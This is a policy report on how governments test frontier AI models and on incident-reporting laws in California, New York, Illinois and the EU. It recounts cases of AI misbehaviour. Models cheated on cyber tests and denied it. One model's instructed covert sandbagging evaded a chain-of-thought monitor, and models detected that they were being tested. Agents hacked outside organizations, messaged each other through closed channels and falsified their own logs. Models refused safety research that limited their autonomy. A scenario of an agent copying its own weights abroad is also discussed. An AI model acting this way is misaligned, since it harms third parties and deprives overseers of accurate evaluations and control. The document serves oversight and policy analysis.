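Governments can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI estimates that the best recent open models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, a government that finds a dangerous cyber skill in a new closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model that no company can withdraw.

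### Testing for loss of control

In misuse tests, the tester asks the model to help with something harmful and sees how much it can do. Loss-of-control tests have to find out what the model does when nobody asks for anything harmful. Testers must consider both capability, since a model that cannot escape the computer it runs on is less of a worry, and propensity, meaning how inclined the model is to misbehave.

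*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The evaluators told each model that it was a research assistant at a frontier AI company and gave it safety research to do. They tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The models often refused to help with research that would reduce their own autonomy. The evaluators took the results as initial evidence that Opus 4.5 had no tendency to sabotage.

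The evidence is preliminary because a model might behave well when it suspects a test. When the evaluators asked the two models directly, both could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from records of real use. A model with a hidden tendency might also wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI found in April that the open-source agent OpenClaw could work out who was running it, even in an isolated environment where the institute had taken steps to conceal this. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

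Apollo Research met the same difficulty with Astra, which it had three days to test, with the chain of thought visible for two of them. In a simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But references to possibly being in a test appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

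Cheating is easier to catch. In July 2026 AISI examined the behavior of five frontier models on its cyber tasks and found that all five had cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked. Cheating may make a model seem better at hacking than it is, so this alignment failure also makes tests for misuse less reliable.

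A model that sandbags, or does badly on a test on purpose, could hide its ability to help with a weapon. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

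Astra was instructed to sandbag in that experiment, and nothing in it suggests that the model does so unprompted. Still, the result undermines the idea that a government could test for misuse and leave loss of control to others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the related argument that a law compelling companies to submit to testing is necessary but not enough if the system can conceal its abilities from its testers.

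### An incident at the institute itself

Testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause a control incident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test targeted real people and organizations. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

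In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack. It opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI could not tell how far the model understood that the people involved were real.

AISI publicly disclosed these actions on 4 August, a week after the last of them. OpenAI took 83 days to disclose the Medicare breach. AISI had a much smaller event to investigate and no customers to lose, but its example shows that fast disclosure is possible.

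AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened that access, set up real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing could resume around 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyber capability.

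### Access to the model and access to the company

Most misuse tests need only the finished model, preferably both with and without safeguards. The finished product is the right thing to test because it is what outsiders can get and misuse. The main exception is the theft of unreleased weights.

Loss of control can begin long before a model is released. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, came out of an internal test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". An institute that first sees a model a few days before its release may miss the most dangerous period.

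| Access | What a tester can learn | Mainly useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model with safeguards | Whether dangerous requests get through | Misuse |
| Finished model without safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting round them | Misuse |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model suspects a test or plans to deceive | Both |
| Versions saved during training | When a bad tendency appeared, and perhaps why | Loss of control |
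| The company's internal monitors | Whether the company would notice misbehaviour | Loss of control |
| Logs of training, tests and internal use | What the model has actually done | Loss of control |

Earlier versions of a model can show how it changed during training, as in the case of Astra. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased, especially during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. This had not happened with the company's previous models, and it was still looking for the cause. AISI could measure the final level of control, but an outsider with only the final model could not have seen the increase.

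Logs also let an institute check developers' claims about their models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks drawn from real work are probably better evidence than invented scenarios, because they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. But an institute cannot check OpenAI's figure without seeing the tasks and the flags.

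Some companies do give more access. In July AISI described how its specialists had attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to see what got past them. Loss-of-control testing requires this sort of access, which AISI obtained through cooperation.

### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

In the United States, CAISI relies on contracts that companies may decline to sign. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Earlier agreements were renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives, so a change of political priorities can alter the terms of access even when the companies are willing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the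 Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its American agreement and a parallel one with AISI, and says the work will help build public trust in AI.

AISI has no more legal power than CAISSI. It cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. If a company refuses to share a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. AISI does have informal influence. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, its findings feed into regular contact with companies and national security agencies.

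*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The US government had interrupted the arrangement even though the companies had no dispute with the institute. This exposed the weakness of Britain's position, because it had no legal claim to enforce. Even a British law might not have helped much if an American company faced contrary pressure from Washington.

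Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that its provider is complying with the law if the documents the Commission requested are insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, when it also gained the power to restrict a model's sale.

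The European Commission's powers to examine models under the AI Act are strongest once a model is on the European market, which suits tests for misuse. The Act exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out before then. Depending on how courts read that exemption, the Commission might have no right to examine a model during training or internal testing, which is when the danger of losing control begins.

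The one real advantage of voluntary access is that a company may show its raw reasoning traces or the gaps in its monitoring to an institute that cannot punish it, even if it would use lawyers to resist the same request from a regulator. AISI seems to value this relationship. It says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wants to work with them on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The disadvantage is that access depends on a company's goodwill, and a company has less reason to grant access when it has more to hide.

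### Auditors inside the companies

In September 2026 a group of 22 authors proposed placing auditors inside AI companies. Wasil and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2024. An embedded auditor would have a desk, a pass and continuous access to training runs and logs, and so would not have to fit the work into the last few days before a release.

The Astra tests are a good argument for embedding auditors in AI companies. Apollo had three days for its tests, and AISI could not finish its agentic tests. METR's investigators gained access to OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor based there since the spring could have seen the warning signs accumulate.

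OpenAI's own staff saw several of the warning signs and let the tests continue. An auditor who saw them too would have made a difference only by telling someone outside the company or by having the authority to demand a pause. A proposal for embedded auditors therefore has to specify whom they report to, how quickly, and what happens next.

Companies reasonably object that every additional person with access to model weights and training methods is another target for spies and another possible source of leaks. Auditors could reduce this risk, though not remove it, by working on the company's own machines, under its security rules and with no right to copy anything. They would not need the weights for much of their work, since they could learn a great deal from alerts, logs and test results.

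People who share an office with a company's staff may also come to see things the company's way. Concern for companies' goodwill influenced some of METR's editing after only six days at OpenAI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this problem by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. AI inspectors would have to rotate much faster, because a model generation lasts months. Paying auditors from public funds and barring them from taking a job with the company soon afterwards would also help.

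Finding qualified auditors would be harder. They have to understand frontier training well enough to recognize problems in it, and people with that knowledge can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, so recruitment is possible on a modest scale. They also warn against overstretching those staff, whom they call the institute's most critical asset. A few auditors at each of the three to five leading developers would be a more realistic start than an inspectorate for the whole industry.

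Most frontier developers are American, and the US government would probably object to foreign officials reading their training logs, since it has already asked companies to withhold finished models from a close ally. American auditors could do the work and share their findings, but CAISI's current mandate does not mention loss of control, the danger for which a permanent presence inside a company would be most useful.

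## What companies must report by law

Governments have no auditors of their own inside AI companies, so they learn of most incidents only if the company tells them. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting laws. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's has applied since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

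Each law lists the events that a company must report and sets a deadline for reporting them. The list matters more than the deadline, because the deadline applies only to events on the list.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

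A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
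- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in the value of a company's shares and risks from information that is available elsewhere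 in much the same form.

The threshold of 50 people is a political choice. In July 2025, the California State Assembly was still considering a version of the bill that set it at more than 100.

Under SB 53's loss-of-control clause, a developer has nothing to report until the system kills or injures someone. Yet few events would be more urgent for a government to know about than a system that nobody can easily bring back under control. A lesser problem is that the statute never defines "loss of control".

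The clause on model weights has the same gap. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury. SB 53's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers weight theft that causes only property damage.

Only the deception clause requires no harm. Under it, the company must decide whether the model was deceiving it or merely malfunctioning, and whether the episode materially raised the risk of an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Two honest safety teams could disagree on these judgments after reading the same logs.

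The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses the risk, so it shortens the deadline for incidents the company must already report and doesn't cover new kinds of events. Fischer and Presta describe it more broadly, as covering any accident that poses such a risk. As written, the rule would not clearly require a company to call the police if it learned that someone was preparing to release a pathogen, though the company would probably do so at once.

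The report can be short, but it must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it plainly and state whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review these reports.

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this provision.

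SB 53 has a second reporting channel that may suit loss of control better. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Most of the control incidents of 2026 began inside companies, during training or testing, so these summaries cover roughly the right activities. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and it could assess its risks in general terms without describing a particular incident.

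### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies its four kinds of critical safety incident and its threshold for catastrophic risk from California's law. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

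New York gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point could matter more than the deadline being shorter than California's. In California, a company might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation is finished. OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. Under New York's wording, a company with good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had happened could not wait until it was certain.

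New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also give the office the names of three people officials can contact and pay a share of its running costs.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as California's law, and loss of control again counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

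Developers in Illinois will have to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must report within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours to a law enforcement or public safety authority if death or serious injury is imminent. The Attorney General can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*.

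Illinois's main addition is that large developers will have to pay for an independent audit every year of whether they have substantially complied with the law. An auditor could therefore find an incident that a company failed to report, although possibly many months late.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use, which effectively means every major developer in the world. The laws' weak point is that they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not have to report on it. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the cutoff. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature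 every year on whether to update the definition that sets this cutoff.

### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American cutoff. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

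A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the EU's definition, whoever or whatever caused it, and property damage of far less than $1 billion can also qualify. But the harm must already have happened, and the EU has no equivalent of California's deception clause.

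The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying out its own weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadlines also apply when a company reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The updates are an advantage over California's system, under which a company could send a few sentences on day 15 without any follow-up.

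Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider it covers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
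| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

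If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to report it to the police or another public safety authority.

### Two invented events

Two hypothetical cases show how these definitions apply to misuse and to loss of control. In both, people stop the danger before anyone gets hurt.

In the first case, a man with some laboratory training gets past a chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot gives him expert-level help with growing and releasing a pathogen. The company notices the conversations, and the police arrest him before he has made anything.

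SB 53 does not require the developer to report the biological weapon plot. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with such a weapon, but developers must report that risk only once it causes harm. The other grounds for reporting don't apply because nobody stole the model's weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. New York and Illinois would not require a report either. In the EU, the plot is not a serious incident because it did not lead to death or any of the other listed harms.

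The Code of Practice offers a slower route. A signatory must update the safety report it gave the AI Office if it has reason to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A safeguard failure this serious might qualify. Without such an update, the police would know about the man, but the agencies responsible for AI might never learn how he got past the safeguards or whether the same trick works on other companies' models.

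In the second case, an AI agent working inside its developer's systems copies its own weights to a rented server abroad. Engineers find the copy four days later, before it has done anything, and delete it.

SB 53's clauses on model weights and loss of control would cover this event, except that both require death or bodily injury. Only the deception clause could apply. If the agent tricked the company's monitoring software to get out, and the escape showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 15 days. If the agent simply used a network permission that an engineer had left open, the developer doesn't have to report it, even though the copy on the server would be equally dangerous.

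Europe's rules treat this case differently because the Code explicitly requires signatories to report within five days if a model removes its own weights. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that the Act's definition does not cover an escape that causes no harm.

| Rule | Foiled biological plot | Agent copies itself and harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report | Within 15 days, but only if the agent deceived its developer and catastrophic risk materially increased |
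| New York RAISE Act | No report | Within 72 hours, on the same conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | Within 72 hours, on the same conditions |
| EU AI Act alone | No report | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | No incident report, possibly an updated safety report | Within 5 days |

Suppose instead that the plot succeeds, and the man releases the pathogen and kills 20 people. A signatory of the EU Code has to report within ten days of learning that its model was involved. Under California's SB 53, the only clause that could apply is the one about catastrophic risk, whose threshold is more than 50 people. A lawyer could argue that a risk of mass death had "materialized" even though fewer people died than it threatened, but the opposite reading is at least as natural. If a model that had escaped control injured one person, the developer would clearly have to report it. So where harm occurs,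 SB 53 is stricter about loss of control than about misuse.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under these laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, which tested the definitions in practice. Nobody died or was physically injured, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion, so in California the deception clause was again the only one that could apply.

The reporting requirement arguably applied, because the agents sent each other messages through channels that OpenAI had meant to close, and some falsified records of their own actions. The exception for tests that elicit deceptive behaviour might not have applied, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It would have been harder to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because METR found that the successful falsification was small in scale.

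California decided that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was a mistake to settle for the narrower bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the three states' shared definition.

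Even if SB 53 had covered these incidents, it would not have required OpenAI or anyone else to warn Hugging Face or Services Australia, the organizations the agents attacked. A covered company has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and officials may pass the report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

In the EU, OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that the law may not have required this. Fischer and Presta explain that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents,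 but it is not binding.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes instead that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI has signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches with a five-day reporting deadline, so the argument for a duty to report is stronger for OpenAI than for a company that has not signed. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, so the five days would have ended on 25 July. A second argument against a duty is that the attack came out of an internal test, and the Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market.

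This uncertainty has already affected another case, discovered later and known as the RubyGems incident after a public library of code. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about it. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. For now, the company decides first, and the regulator may have to learn of the incident some other way before it can disagree.

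The AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported that the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

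Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these events at all. The inquiry is a request for information, which is an earlier and milder step than an investigation, although Fischer and Presta call it an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The guidance alone cannot settle whether a cyberattack without physical harm is a serious incident, but a formal decision could.

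### How wide the triggers should be

Workload is a good reason to keep the definitions narrow. In an AISI test that went wrong in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar attempts would have more than 1,500 actions to report. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary use, because AISI had given those agents internet access and difficult hacking tasks, but large developers also run far more than 10,000 tests.

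A state emergency office could not read thousands of such reports carefully and might miss an important one. Companies afraid of a penalty would make this worse by reporting everything. A test based on death or injury is at least easy for them to apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how incident information is sorted among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

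Companies also worry about trade secrets. A useful incident report may reveal how a company trains and monitors its models, or describe an unfixed security hole. SB 53 already addresses much of this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing them. Reports could still leak, but that is mainly a reason to limit how many officials can see them and to store them securely.

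*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues for starting with mandated transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a fair defence of the approach that all three states took. But a transparency law is useful only if it produces the right information, and the reporting duty in SB 53 produced no mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary of critical safety incidents. If officials apply the same threshold to other cases, the first summary may contain little about the control incidents of 2026.

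The best argument for wider reporting triggers is in SB 53's own findings, where the legislature wrote that timely reports would let the government respond if models developed capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". A law that requires reports only after someone is injured gives officials little help with this. For misuse, they lose the chance to learn from a failed attack before somebody tries again. For loss of control, the delay could be worse. If the concern is extinction, officials have to rely on precursors, and an agent copying itself to an outside server is one of the clearest.

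Earlier bills defined reportable incidents more widely. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These included the theft or escape of model weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a very similar list, but lawmakers later replaced it with the one in California's SB 53. Either earlier list would probably have covered the self-copying agent if its escape demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The California Legislature also narrowed several definitions in SB 53 and added exemptions during 2025.

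In August 2026 OpenAI asked for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Companies rarely ask for stricter regulation of themselves a month after an embarrassing incident, and the request makes it harder for other developers to claim that any extension would be unworkable. Still, when Chen's article appeared on 22 August, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and had not yet told Services Australia, so a company that supports wider reporting in principle may still be slow to report when the law leaves the timing to it.

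On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations that would expand the state's incident reporting. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which would have to handle the extra reports.

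A modest extension could avoid most of the workload problem. The legislature could remove the death-or-injury condition from the clause on model weights, so that companies had to report every confirmed theft or escape of a frontier model. It could also add two kinds of incident: unauthorized access by an AI agent to another organization's computers, which would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and confirmed expert-level help to someone trying to build a weapon capable of mass casualties, even if the police stop that person in time. These events should be rare enough for a small office to examine each one, and companies could describe them without waiting to count victims.

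The next governor will handle any change to the law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

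## Near misses, triage and protection from liability

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The guidance covers far more events than the state laws do.

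### Control incidents and near misses

The agencies define a control incident as AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures for human oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The limits can be implicit, so the operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the exact action.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat its action as instructed.

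In a control incident an AI system causes the trouble, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. The Hugging Face intrusion was both. Hoefer explains that Anthropic's visa applications were only a control incident because the model hacked nothing. People directed the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, so it was only a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples of control incidents without hacking include agents that move physical machinery or make payments without authorization.

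A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an engineer might discover that a test computer meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet for a week, then confirm from the logs that no agent used it. This would be a near miss because an agent that explored more might have got out.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss differently, as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. The messages that OpenAI's agents began sending each other in May would be near misses under that definition, but they were probably already control incidents under the federal one, because OpenAI had meant to prevent them. The federal definition seems better for loss of control because officials can apply it without guessing what harm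 might have followed.

It closes a gap in California's law, because an agent that copies itself to a rented server causes a control incident whether or not it deceived anyone. It does less for misuse. If a man talks a chatbot into helping him grow a pathogen, that is not a control incident, because he gave the instructions.

### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The events of 2026 offer an example of what can go wrong at each one.

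| Stage | Practices | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond | OpenAI's agents found a route to the internet and a way to message each other |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors | The hacking test ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down the activity | OpenAI found another version of the model running six days after staff reported a full shutdown |
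| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July before managers understood that agents were cooperating |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach |

Much of the preparation is ordinary computer security, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and letting it reach only approved addresses. The less familiar advice is to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any weakness in the setup. The agencies also want companies to run drills, to look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, and to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July if it had known whose agents had broken in.

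The first reporting practice, coordinating with affected parties, addresses the largest gap in the state laws, which do not require a company to warn the organization its agent attacked. The agencies have created channels for companies to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Hoefer notes that the agencies also expect companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. Tamper-resistant logs would have helped METR, whose investigators found that the Hugging Face agents had falsified some of their own records.

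### After a report arrives

An official who receives a report has to decide how serious it is and who else needs to know. This triage matters more as the definition of an incident widens. The five models that cheated in AISI's cyber tests may all have broken an implicit limit, but that isn't serious enough to alert a minister in the middle of the night.

In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 contains no severity scale, so the office will have to devise its own. The office has started to acquire some expertise. Michael Chen, who now works there, helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53.

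Singer and colleagues want California to make an early decision on triage and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Under their approach, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the companies' claims, so the office should not accept a company's own grading of an incident as final. A company that misjudges an event will probably write a reassuring report, as OpenAI did when it told Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials.

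According to Fischer and Presta, the EU AI Office has already had to make this kind of judgment, and found OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. The Code of Practice's deadlines give the office a rough order of urgency, in which deaths come only third, perhaps because it takes time to establish that a model contributed to one. But the deadlines only determine when companies must report, and an official with 50 reports still has to choose which to read first.

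The federal guidance also leaves this unsettled. Each company is supposed to write its own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies list a scoring method as future work. Until they produce one, two developers could score the same escape differently.

NIST is working on the wider problem. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). Raunak and Cihon presented their work at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, IR 8621, and the next steps, which include updating the standard guidance on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. For example, if a bank's AI agent escapes its limits, the bank and the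 developer need to know in advance which of them decides how to respond.

A useful severity score would need different questions for misuse and for control incidents. For misuse, officials need to know whether the person is still free, how much expert help the model gave, and whether the same method works on other models. For a control incident, they should ask what the agent reached, whether it hid its actions, and how many working controls were left to prevent something worse. For example, officials can treat a blocked attempt to copy model weights as routine if the first of four barriers stopped it, but should be alarmed if it got as far as the last.

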